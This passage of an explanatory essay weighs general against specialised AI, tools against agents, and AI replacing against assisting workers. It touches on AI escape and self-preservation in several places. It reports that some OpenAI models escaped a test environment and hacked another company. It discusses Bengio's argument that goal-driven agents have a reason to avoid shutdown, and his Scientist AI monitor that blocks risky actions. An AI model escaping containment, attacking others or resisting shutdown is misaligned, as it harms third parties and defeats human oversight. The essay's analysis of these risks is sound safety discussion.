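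Kapoor and Narayanan concede much of this. They doubt that recursive self-improvement could speed up without limit, citing the cost of computing, the need for real-world data, and researchers' habit of pursuing the same popular ideas. But they allow that they could be wrong, and want early warning systems for it. They also note that a system might count as AGI but be far from improving itself, or be close to improving itself without counting as AGI, which is a good reason to measure research ability directly.

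OpenAI already assesses whether its models can help with AI self-improvement without deciding whether they are AGI. Its 2025 safety framework set the "High" threshold for this capability at roughly the help that each of its researchers would get from a capable engineering assistant, which is well short of automating the research. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the threshold, as Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI judged that the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol does not meet it.

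## Specialised systems or one general system

Machines reach human level at different times in different skills, so developers can choose which skills to work on. Some researchers think developers should build specialised systems, each for one task or field, and stop aiming for a single machine that can do everything people do. Some argue that this is better engineering, and others argue that it is safer. These are separate claims, since a specialised system could be safer than a general one but worse at its job.

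### The comparison with flight

The engineering argument is older than the term AGI. Hayes and Ford (1995), in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, compared AI with early aviation. For centuries inventors tried to make machines that flew like birds, with flapping wings and even feathers. Birds were the only large flying things anyone could study, so copying them made sense while nobody knew which of their features mattered. Engineers made much faster progress once they set functional goals instead. The Wright brothers solved lift, stability and steering one at a time, using box kites and launch catapults. Engineers discovered the airfoil by experimenting with aircraft, and only then recognized it in a gull's wing.

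Hayes and Ford thought that Turing's imitation game was a poor goal for AI. A program gets no credit for partial success, and it benefits from hiding whatever it does better than people. One contest-winning program deliberately mistyped words and then corrected them at human typing speed. A similar test for flight would require an aircraft that nobody could tell from a bird by watching it fly. No aircraft could pass, because none can land on a branch or scoop a fish from the sea, though some fly at three times the speed of sound. Hayes and Ford preferred to build "useful idiot savants" for jobs such as mowing lawns and preparing taxes, because the world already has plenty of people.

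Whitby (1997), in *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley*, also made the comparison with flight, and warned that researchers were building intellectual statues when people needed intellectual tools. He predicted that a machine would probably never pass the Turing test, partly because few people would have much use for one that could. Hayes and Ford also suspected that human conversation might always be beyond computers. All three were too pessimistic, since programs now pass five-minute versions of the test and chatbots are among the most widely used software. Developers achieved this partly by imitation, training models to predict text that people had written. But they did not copy the brain in any detail, so the comparison with flight is still a good guide to how a machine can work.

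The comparison with flight is a weaker argument for specialised systems. The Wright brothers gave up copying birds, but they did not build an aircraft for just one route. A developer can likewise stop using people as the model and still want a machine that can do nearly everything.

### Six traps

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object to AGI as the shared goal of a whole field. They describe six "traps", problems that AI research already had and that they think talk of AGI makes worse.

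One argument against AGI as a target is that it creates an illusion of consensus, in which people who use the same word for different goals may never discuss which goal they should have. OpenAI, for example, has one definition of AGI in its charter and another in its agreement with Microsoft, which reportedly required systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Someone who hears that the company is close to AGI could have either definition in mind.

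They also argue that vague goals supercharge bad science, because nobody can refute a claim that has no exact meaning. In one of their examples, researchers said a model had "imagination" because it could link objects to their visual context, without showing that this resembled the human ability.

Anyone who assumes that a measure of intelligence is value-neutral is treating a choice about values as a technical matter. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's "universal intelligence" measures how well a system achieves goals across all computable environments. Calling this intelligence involves a judgment about which abilities are worth having, even though the measure is defined mathematically.

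In the goal lottery, what researchers work on depends on luck or incentives. Many compete for the top score on a popular benchmark because it brings prestige and money, even if the score poorly predicts how the model performs in real use.

Generality debt is named after technical debt, the extra work that shortcuts in software create later. A developer who promises a system for everything can put off deciding what it is for. Engineers normally test a product under its standard operating conditions, which is hard to do if the product has no standard conditions.

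The last trap is normalized exclusion, in which the people a system affects and experts from other fields have little say in its goals. Photo software from several large companies labelled Black people as gorillas, and the problem remained more than eight years after it became known.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state their goals specifically, pursue many of them at once, and include more communities and disciplines in choosing them. For example, the field could spread computing power more evenly among different approaches instead of putting most of it into AGI. They concede that a better definition of AGI might avoid some of the traps, and credit Morris and colleagues at DeepMind with avoiding the illusion of consensus. But they doubt that any definition could rid the term of its hype.

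This is a strong case against using "AGI" loosely, but a weaker one for specialised systems. The software that mislabelled people had the narrow job of sorting photos, and researchers also compete for scores on specialised benchmarks. Pursuing many goals also doesn't require many systems. A hospital could set the specific goal of spotting fractures in X-rays, compare how well different systems perform, and find that a general model does it best.

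### Why a specialist might do better

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, argue for specialised systems in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They first argue that even human intelligence isn't general. For example, Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, but he plays badly compared with an ordinary chess program. They argue that people seem general to themselves because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

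Demis Hassabis answered that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In his view, the brain is general because it could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. Both points seem right, but neither settles what to build, since a machine could be very useful even if it covered only the problems people care about.

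Their mathematical argument rests on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that every learning method does equally well when averaged over all possible problems. A method can therefore do better on some problems only by doing worse on others. They also point to "negative transfer", in which training a model on one task makes it worse at another because the tasks compete for the same capacity.

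The theorem is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because most of the problems it averages over are random noise that nobody wants to solve. Useful problems have a lot in common, so practice at programming may make a model better at mathematics. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks helps when the tasks share a structure. They also accept that a general system could match a specialist if it sent each task to a specialised part of itself, as some large models already do. That makes their claim hard to refute, since any general model that beats a specialist might be specialising internally.

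They also doubt that today's language models can do long tasks reliably. If each token, or piece of a word, has an independent 0.1% chance of going wrong and the model never corrects a mistake, the chance of getting through 10,000 tokens without an error is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. But models now complete software tasks that take people many hours, so at least one of these assumptions must be wrong. For example, models can correct mistakes by running a test, noticing an error and trying again.

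Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI as a goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. This goal is at least as ambitious as most definitions of AGI, but they expect many architectures and specialised modules to achieve it, rather than a single model that does everything.

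### AlphaFold

Their best example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. To find a shape by experiment, scientists have to purify the protein, often crystallise it, and examine it with methods such as X-rays. Earlier programs predicted shapes with at most 60% accuracy. AlphaFold 2 reached almost 90% in 2021, according to The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale*.

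Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* offers more than 260 million predicted protein structures for free. According to FEBS Network's *AlphaFold five years on*, over 3 million researchers in more than 190 countries have used it. The work also won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold achieved this without being able to hold a conversation or do anything else on a list of human abilities.

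A specialised project can also finish. DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team in August 2026. Randolph's *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* explains that the system had largely accomplished its task and that outside researchers were already continuing the work. In May, a newer specialised system, ESMFold2, had greatly expanded the set of known proteins (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026, *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*).

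Protein folding suited a specialised system unusually well because it has a clearly defined input and output, and decades of experiments had given DeepMind thousands of known structures to train on. Many valuable tasks have neither advantage.

### General models that overtook specialists

Programming contests offer one of the clearest comparisons, because OpenAI built both kinds of system. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how the company prepared its general model o1 for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. Engineers trained it further on programming problems and designed a strategy for choosing which answers to submit. The specialised version, o1-ioi, wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem. The engineers' software grouped programs that gave the same outputs on test inputs, ranked the groups, and submitted up to 50 answers per problem,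 the limit for human contestants.

OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a newer general model. The model wrote about 1,000 programs for each problem, and the researchers simply submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to write.

| System | Rating on the contest site Codeforces | Olympiad score (gold: about 360) |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | Not reported |
| o1 with extra contest training | 1807 | Not reported |
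| o1-ioi, with the full strategy | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 395.64 |

Specialisation raised o1's rating by 541 points, and three quarters of that gain came from the hand-designed strategy. But o3 gained almost as much again without that strategy. During training, o3 had learned to check its own work, for example by writing a slow but simple program and comparing its answers with those of a faster program.

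The comparison is uneven, because o3 was newer and OpenAI had used far more computing power to train it. It shows that a specialised model can lose its lead to the next general model, but specialising can still be useful at a given time because it can help a team without the largest general model catch up. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, used similar methods of grouping and ranking to bring a freely available model to gold-medal level on the 2025 problems. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes another pipeline built for these contests.

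Olympiad mathematics changed in a similar way. In 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 scored 28 out of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), people first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. Human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

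A year later, a version of DeepMind's general model Gemini scored 35 points, working from the ordinary text of the problems and within the time limit. An experimental general-purpose model from OpenAI also solved five of the six problems, according to Storyboard18's *AI thinks like a mathematician! OpenAI model solves olympiad problems* (2025). Gemini was still partly specialised, but the specialisation was now in its training and instructions rather than in the system's design. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that DeepMind gave it extra training in mathematical reasoning, a collection of good solutions, and hints on how to approach olympiad problems.

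By 2026 a general model could produce new mathematics. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The best known arrangements, based on square grids, gave a count that grew only slightly faster than n, and mathematicians widely believed that no arrangement could do much better. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved this belief by finding arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or directed it at this problem. The proof applied advanced number theory to a geometry problem, a connection that is easier to find for a system that knows both fields.

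General models have also overtaken specialists outside mathematics and programming:

- *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tests reasoning about experiments. The 24 general models averaged 37.3%, and four models specialised in science averaged 25.0%.
- *ELBench* (2026) tests models for education. Within months of the release of two specialised models, general ones had matched or passed their scores through ordinary updates.
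- *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) compares a very large general model with a biology model trained on essentially the same data. On predicting how brightly proteins glow, they scored 78.14 and 2.57.

Size explains part of this. The biology model was much smaller, and the best science model was large and also the most recent. None of these tests included a system like AlphaFold. The specialists that lost were mostly language models with extra training in one subject. The general models' training data probably already covered much of that subject, as *ELBench* suggests, so the extra training added little.

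### Where specialised systems still win

The clearest advantage of specialised systems is cost. *Exstill* (2026) cites an estimate by Belcak and colleagues that a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. A small model with the right training can do a narrow, repetitive job just as well as a large one.

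*Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (2026) describes a company system in which a specially trained 8-billion-parameter model took over a task from a large one. This cut the cost of a thousand decisions from between $1.90 and $7.70 to between $0.19 and $0.38. The small model was also the most consistent of the models tested. The lower prices assume that its chip is always busy. If the chip were idle half the time, each decision would cost twice as much, still well below the old price.

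Small models can also run on a user's own computer, where they answer quickly, work offline, and don't require sending private documents to another company. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) found that small models rival the leading general models at identifying relationships between the people and things in a text.

Specialised systems can still be more accurate where general training data is of little help. *OraclePhys* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 4,000 simulated structures to predict how buildings respond to forces. The model scored 0.30 higher than Claude Opus 4.8, even after Claude received 32 worked examples. Claude did about as well as a formula written in 30 lines of code. But Claude saw far fewer examples than the trained model, so the result mostly shows the value of the training data.

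In other cases, the result depends on which general model is used for comparison. *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026) tested models on detecting anxiety in social media posts. A small model trained for the task scored 0.812, just above GPT-5.6 Luna at 0.806 and below Claude Sonnet 5 at 0.846. Narrow tasks can also require broad skills. In *Specialized Decision Models vs. General-Purpose LLMs* (2026), a model built to choose among fixed answers came last on mathematical reasoning, behind 19 general models. The questions required it to calculate an answer before choosing one.

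For reliability, the best arrangement may be a general system whose work a specialised one checks. A proof checker does not come up with proofs, but it verifies them far more reliably than any language model. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude helped to find is 17 million lines long, and no human yet fully understands it. Mathematicians accepted it as correct within a day because it was written in Lean, a programming language for proofs, and several proof-checking programs had confirmed every step, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* and International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

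### Safety through limits

The safety arguments for specialised systems don't depend on those systems performing better. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that AI could provide superhuman abilities without anyone building a single superhuman agent, a system that chooses its own actions to pursue goals. He started from current practice, in which companies build a system for a task, such as translation, test it, and offer it as a service. As AI automates more of this work, companies can produce new services faster. This would be a form of recursive self-improvement spread across many systems and people, with no machine rewriting itself. Together, the services could eventually do any task, including developing services for new tasks.

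Each service would have a bounded job and limited resources. A service that designs bridges would not need more computers once it had delivered the design. People could also use one service to check another, or compare answers from systems that different teams had trained. The services are difficult to combine, however, because a long project needs something to divide up the work, call the right services and respond when a step fails. People are slow at this, and a machine that did it would be close to the general agent Drexler hoped to avoid.

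Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a different limit in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would be general, with knowledge of every field, but would have no goals and take no actions. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Bengio's main worry about agents is that almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid being switched off, and a system that only estimates what is true should have no such reason.

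Bengio and colleagues also suggested using a Scientist AI to supervise agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if that probability exceeded a set limit. The limit would have to be very low for an agent that acts often. If each action carried a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, a million independent actions would carry a 63% chance of at least one disaster. Somebody could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and connecting its answers to a program that carries them out.

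In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argued against building systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent all at once. AlphaFold is extremely capable but narrow, and it does nothing until someone gives it a protein. A self-driving car acts by itself, but only on the road. A system with all three properties could independently do most of what people do, which would make it much harder to control. Aguirre wanted companies to build powerful tools that lack at least one of these properties.

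Drexler would limit the scope of each system, Bengio would remove its goals, and Aguirre would allow it any two of his three properties but not all three. None of these limits prevents people from misusing a tool. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues changed a specialised program for discovering medicines so that it favoured poisonous molecules. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX.

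### The pressure to turn tools into agents

The dispute over tools and agents began before these proposals. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky suggested that advanced AI could work like a map program, which calculates and displays a route but leaves the driving to the user. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that such tools would lose out to agents.

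Companies have an economic reason to build agents rather than tools. A tool has to wait for a person to read its advice and act on it, so a company that lets its system act directly will be faster and cheaper. High-speed trading is an extreme case, where a system would be useless if a person had to approve each order. Acting can also make a system more intelligent, because an agent can choose which experiment to run, which data to collect and how long to think about a problem, and it learns from the results. An agent might therefore be the best adviser even for people who want only good advice.

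Developments up to 2026 mostly support Gwern on the economics. Companies first sold language models as chatbots that answered questions, then built agents by connecting similar models to software that let them run programs and use websites. OpenAI uses such agents for its own research. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot designed its K3 model to program as an agent and openly trained it with agent benchmarks in mind. Gwern's claim about intelligence also has some support, since o3 learned to write programs and test them by running them.

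The spread of agents has brought some of the risks that worried Aguirre. The OpenAI models that escaped a test environment and hacked another company were capable, general and able to act for long periods without supervision. A system like AlphaFold could not have done this, however accurate it became. Gwern explains why companies will want agents, but not why agents will be safe, so his argument does not answer this concern. If anything, it strengthens the case for rules, because a company that sold only tools would lose customers to rivals that sold agents.

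Agents have not made Drexler's services obsolete either. Belcak and colleagues estimated that small specialised models could handle 40–70% of the calls that three agent programs made to large models. An agent built this way would be a general system that plans the work and passes many steps to cheap, bounded services. This is close to the structure Drexler described, except that a machine would manage the whole task.

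The pressure to turn a tool into an agent also varies. A programmer wants working software, so a system that writes, tests and repairs code is worth much more than one that only suggests the next line. A biologist who uses AlphaFold wants the shape of a protein, and AlphaFold's prediction already provides it. AlphaFold can therefore remain a tool and still compete commercially with agents. But an agent can also use AlphaFold, so keeping the tool narrow does not limit what the combined system can do.

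## Replacing people or assisting them

A specialised machine can put people out of work as easily as a general one. The automatic telephone switch did only one thing, but it almost eliminated the job of switchboard operator, which once employed more than 200,000 Americans, as Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb note in *The Turing Transformation* (2023). But a general chatbot may only help a lawyer write letters faster. Economists call a machine a substitute if it replaces a worker, and a complement if it makes the worker more productive. Some of them argue that AI researchers build too many substitutes because progress in the field has always been measured against human abilities.

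### Early plans for helping people think

The goal of assisting people is almost as old as AI research. In 1957 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recorded how he spent his working hours and found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time preparing to think. He once took several hours to make the results of six experiments comparable, and then needed a few seconds to learn what he wanted to know. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) proposed that people should set goals, form hypotheses, judge results and handle rare situations that the program did not cover, while computers searched, calculated and plotted graphs.

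He did not expect this partnership to last forever, and conceded that machines would probably outdo the brain at most things eventually. He cited an Air Force study group that expected machines to do little important military thinking on their own before 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

The engineer Douglas Engelbart treated a trained person and their tools, language and methods as a single system to improve. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) describes an imagined architect designing a building on a screen. The computer redraws the site after each change and calculates that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect still makes the design decisions. Engelbart recommended starting with tools for computer programmers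 and using each gain in effectiveness to pursue the next. This resembles Good's feedback loop, except that people remain part of it. Engelbart's laboratory later invented the computer mouse, and architects now work much as he described.

### The Turing Trap

*The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) is the best-known economic argument against imitating people. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, argues that a worker who knows something the company needs can bargain for higher pay and a say in decisions, because nobody else can own what is in the worker's head. Once that knowledge is built into a machine, the company can own and copy it, and has less reason to pay the worker well. If this happens to enough people, income moves to the owners of the machines, and political power tends to follow. Everyone else then lacks the power to change the situation, which is why he calls it a trap.

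A machine that does something new can make workers more valuable. Employers will pay more for someone with a bulldozer than for someone with a shovel. Jet engines made each pilot far more productive, and people flew so much more that airlines needed more pilots. The effect on jobs depends on demand. If each pilot can carry ten times as many passengers and people fly twenty times as much, the number of pilots doubles. If people fly only five times as much, the number of pilots halves.

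Brynjolfsson also argues that copying people creates less wealth than extending what they can do. If the ancient Greeks had owned machines that did all their jobs, from herding sheep to chanting over the sick, they would have had plenty of leisure and pottery, but nothing like modern health or living standards, because most of the value created since then has come from new goods. This is a good argument against automating a fixed list of jobs, but a weaker one against human-level AI, because people also invent things, and machines that matched the Greeks at everything could also have done mathematics and engineering.

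He thinks researchers, managers and governments have reasons to favour copying. For a researcher, human performance proves that a task is possible and makes success easy to measure. A manager can replace one task at a time without reorganising the business. Replacing a bookshop's cashiers with robots would have saved a little money, but Amazon gained much more by changing how people find and buy books.

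Governments favour machines through taxes. In 2021 the top US federal tax rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains. Brynjolfsson compares two companies that each make $1 billion in profit, and the one with a thousand employees generates far more tax than the one with none. This example doesn't prove much by itself, because the wages are extra income on top of the same profit, but the difference in rates does favour machines. Brynjolfsson proposes taxing labour and capital more equally, supporting training, and replacing the Turing test with benchmarks for things people cannot do alone.

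### Automation that saves little

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue that the machines most likely to harm workers are those only slightly cheaper than people. In 2019 they called these "so-so" technologies. Typical examples are self-checkout tills and automated phone lines. When a machine takes over a task from workers, the savings let customers and companies spend more on other things, which creates jobs. If the savings are small, they create few jobs to make up for the lost work.

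Suppose that a supermarket chain pays 100 cashiers $40,000 each, or $4 million a year. If machines can do the same work for $3.8 million, the chain saves $200,000, enough to pay five people elsewhere at the same wage. If the machines cost $1 million, the saving could pay 75 people. All 100 cashiers lose their jobs either way. (The calculation leaves out the people who make and repair the machines.)

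Taxes can make the result worse. If they add $1 million to the cost of employing the cashiers and nothing to the cost of machines, the chain would save $500,000 by buying machines for $4.5 million, even though the machines cost more than the cashiers' pay.

This is mainly an argument against mediocre automation. Very capable AI should save much more, but it could also take the jobs that the savings would otherwise create. The 75 new jobs exist only if people can still do them better or more cheaply than machines.

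### Designing AI to support workers

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They imagine three tools for aircraft mechanics:

- An "automator" tells an untrained person exactly what to do, so airlines no longer need to pay for expertise.
- An assistant suggests tests and repairs to a trained mechanic. This helps most mechanics, but experienced ones may face more competition from beginners.
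- A training tool prepares mechanics to maintain spacecraft, where there are so few existing workers that hardly anyone loses.

By their standard, only technology that creates new tasks is clearly pro-worker. They cite an estimate that more than 60% of American workers in 2018 had specialties that did not exist in 1940. They also think AI is better suited to giving advice than to working alone, because an adviser can make some mistakes and still be useful. They blame the shortage of such tools partly on companies' incentives and partly on an ideology that treats AGI as the highest goal. Their proposals include public investment in AI for health care and education, changes to the tax code, and protection for workers whose expertise companies use to train AI.

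New jobs are not always good ones. Amazon, Brynjolfsson's example of reinvention, created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that most were in warehouses and delivery, where pay was low because many people could do the work, and that automation now threatens some of these jobs.

In *wtf is pro worker ai*, Gans finds a conflict in the definition. Expertise earns high pay partly because it is scarce, and a tool that gives more people the same abilities makes it less scarce. Schools do this too. When few people could read, those who could did very well, but nobody thinks universal education was bad for workers. Gans also argues that economists cannot reliably predict which technologies will help workers, so governments should identify a specific market failure before promoting any. This is a strong objection to choosing technologies in advance,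 but it applies less to tax rates. Brynjolfsson also preferred broad incentives because officials could not sort the technologies.

Gans and his co-authors had earlier argued that copying a human skill can help most workers. In their model, a job has a skilled half and an easy half. In an illustrative case, one worker in three has the skill and earns $100 for two hours' work, while the other two earn $60 each in other jobs. An AI system then takes over the skilled half, so anyone can do the job by spending both hours on the easy half. Each worker now produces $140, after allowing for the effort wasted by splitting the job, and the AI costs $56, which leaves $84 per worker.

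If competition between employers passes all of this on in wages, the unskilled workers go from $60 to $84 and the skilled one falls from $100 to $84. Total pay rises from $220 to $252, and the pay gap disappears. Agrawal and colleagues call this a "Turing Transformation". But if every worker already had the skill, adopting the same AI would cut everyone's pay to $84. Companies could threaten this in wage negotiations even if they never bought the system.

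Their real example is the London taxi driver, who typically studied the city's streets for three or four years to pass a test. Phone maps made that knowledge free, which lowered taxi drivers' wages but let millions of other people drive for companies such as Uber. The benefit lasts only as long as machines cannot drive, and driverless taxis already carry passengers in several American cities.

### How people perform with AI

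Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a software company that gradually gave an AI assistant to its customer-support staff. Using data on 5,172 agents, they compared those who had the tool with those still waiting for it. The assistant followed each conversation and suggested replies, which the agent could use or ignore. It raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents improved by about 30%, while the best ones became only slightly faster and their quality fell a little.

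Agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. They also seem to have learned from it, since they still did better than before when it stopped working. The tool was trained partly on conversations of the company's best agents, who benefited little from it and got no extra pay for the use of their conversations. Acemoglu and colleagues would protect workers' expertise in cases like this.

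Laboratory results are less encouraging. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people without it, by 0.64 standard deviations. But the pair did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23. Two of the experiments show why:

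| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Human-AI pairs tended to gain when the person was better than the AI, and lose when the AI was better. A person who is good at a task can probably also tell when the AI is wrong, while someone who is bad at it may overrule good advice and accept bad advice. Pairs did relatively better at creating things, such as text or images, than at making decisions, though only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks.

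Vaccaro and colleagues set a demanding standard, because an employer may not know in advance whether the person or the AI is better. Their experiments also date from 2020 to mid-2023. AI has since become better than people at many more tasks, so a human partner may now reduce performance more often.

Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, want AI to be a good team member that recognises when it can't solve a problem alone and asks for help. They share Hayes and Ford's objection to copying people, and add that an AI worker with a humanlike psychology might suffer and that building one would amount to building a slave. Their emphasis on teamwork fits the experiments, but people would also need to recognise their own limits.

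### Microsoft's diagnosis study

The latest results suggest that AI may not need the expert for some medical tasks, although medicine is a natural place for AI to assist experts. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a comparison of general physicians with an AI system called MAI-DxO. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the study, explains the method. The physician or AI asks questions, orders tests and decides when to give a diagnosis. A separate language model has the patient's file and provides only the information requested.

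IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* gives the published results:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians with reference materials |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from a medical journal | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 emergency department cases | 80.3% | 46.8% |

MAI-DxO uses several AI agents that discuss a case like a team of doctors, but most of its accuracy came from the general model underneath. According to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, GPT-5 with a short prompt scored 78.9% on the hard cases, and the team of agents added only about four points. The agents also reduced the estimated cost of tests by about $3,000 per case, from $8,400.

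The physicians worked alone, and the study did not test the specialists or teams who usually handle such hard cases in hospitals. This probably exaggerates the AI's lead on the journal cases, but is less of a problem for the emergency cases. The simulation also left out examining and talking to a real patient. Microsoft plans a hospital study in Boston to compare the system's recommendations with doctors' decisions.

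These results compare AI with doctors who did not have it, so they don't show how well a doctor using MAI-DxO would do. By a rough calculation, the doctor might not help. Suppose a doctor reviews 100 of MAI-DxO's diagnoses on the hard cases, notices all 17 errors, and replaces each with a diagnosis that has a 36% chance of being right. That corrects about six. If the doctor also overrules one in ten of the 83 correct diagnoses, about eight become wrong, and the pair scores 81%. On the emergency cases, the pair would gain about one point under the same assumptions. Real doctors would not notice every error, so the true result could easily be worse.

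Ethan Goh and colleagues found something similar in an earlier trial, in 2024, when they gave 50 physicians difficult cases and let half of them use GPT-4. The median score was 76% for physicians with the model and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points more than the physicians without it. The physicians had little training in using the model, so practice might help.

Diagnosis is also only part of a doctor's job. Brynjolfsson notes that radiologists have 26 tasks besides reading mammograms, including comforting patients and planning care with other doctors. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training as radiologists, but hospitals were still training and hiring them a decade later.

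### Employment in exposed jobs

If AI mainly replaces people, employment should fall first in jobs whose tasks it can do. In August 2025 Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported signs of this in records from ADP, a large American payroll company. Since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed occupations, after allowing for changes that affected whole companies. Employment of older workers in the same occupations was stable or growing. Employment fell in occupations where people mostly used AI to automate work, but not in those where they mostly used it for assistance.

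This fits the distinction between substitutes and complements well, but AI may not be the only cause. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose. The decline also began just after ChatGPT appeared, when it could do little of a programmer's job.

Broader studies found almost no effect. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, they ruled out average effects on pay or hours larger than 1%. Users saved about 3% of their working time, and AI had created new tasks for about 8% of workers, such as teachers who now had to check whether students had used it. In October 2025, researchers at Yale and Brookings also found no clear disruption in the mix of American occupations.

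These findings are compatible because a company that stops hiring beginners can leave the pay and hours of its existing staff unchanged, and young people in exposed jobs are a small share of all workers. Customer service was one of the occupations in which young people fared worse, even though beginners had gained most from the support assistant. If a tool makes beginners 30% more productive, 77 of them can do the work of 100, so a company with no more customers than before needs fewer beginners. All these studies cover the labour market before the much more capable agents of 2026.

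### Whether assistance can last

Chess gives some support to Licklider's view that partnership is temporary. In the mid-2000s a good player with a computer could beat the best programs, but programs are now so strong that a human partner adds almost nothing. The same could happen in other work as AI improves, since the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed suggest that people no longer improve the result once the machine is clearly better.

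Companies can also replace people too early. In 2024 the payments company Klarna said its chatbot was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. The next year it began recruiting people again, after its chief executive admitted that cutting costs had lowered quality. People and AI may work together for much longer in jobs that involve physical work or customers who want to deal with a person.

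Developers have limited control over whether AI replaces people or assists them. They can choose to build a teaching aid instead of an automatic teacher, but they increasingly sell general models, which one company can use to advise its employees and another can use to replace them. Companies can change that decision whenever the model improves or wages rise. Changing taxes or training subsidies would affect those decisions directly, though a small tax difference will not preserve a job that a machine can do at a tenth of the cost.

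Having a machine assist a person can also mean the work is done worse, if the machine would do better alone. Everyone is a patient at some point, and most patients would rather have the right diagnosis than protect a doctor's bargaining power. Automation can also free people from dangerous or boring work. If society shared the gains, most people could be better off with full automation than with jobs that exist mainly to keep them employed.

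Brynjolfsson accepts that a fully automated economy could share its output widely, but doubts that it would keep doing so. People no longer needed for production would depend on decisions by those who controlled the machines. He compares this with free trade, where the winners mostly did not compensate the losers as economists had expected.

However, people also have sources of bargaining power other than work. Pensioners receive large public incomes partly because they vote. Norway put its oil revenue into a public fund, although few Norwegians work in the oil industry. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and its government still depended on taxpayers and workers. People would therefore have much more power to demand ownership of the machines, or a share of their output, while employers still needed their labour.

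## How forecasts of human-level AI move investment

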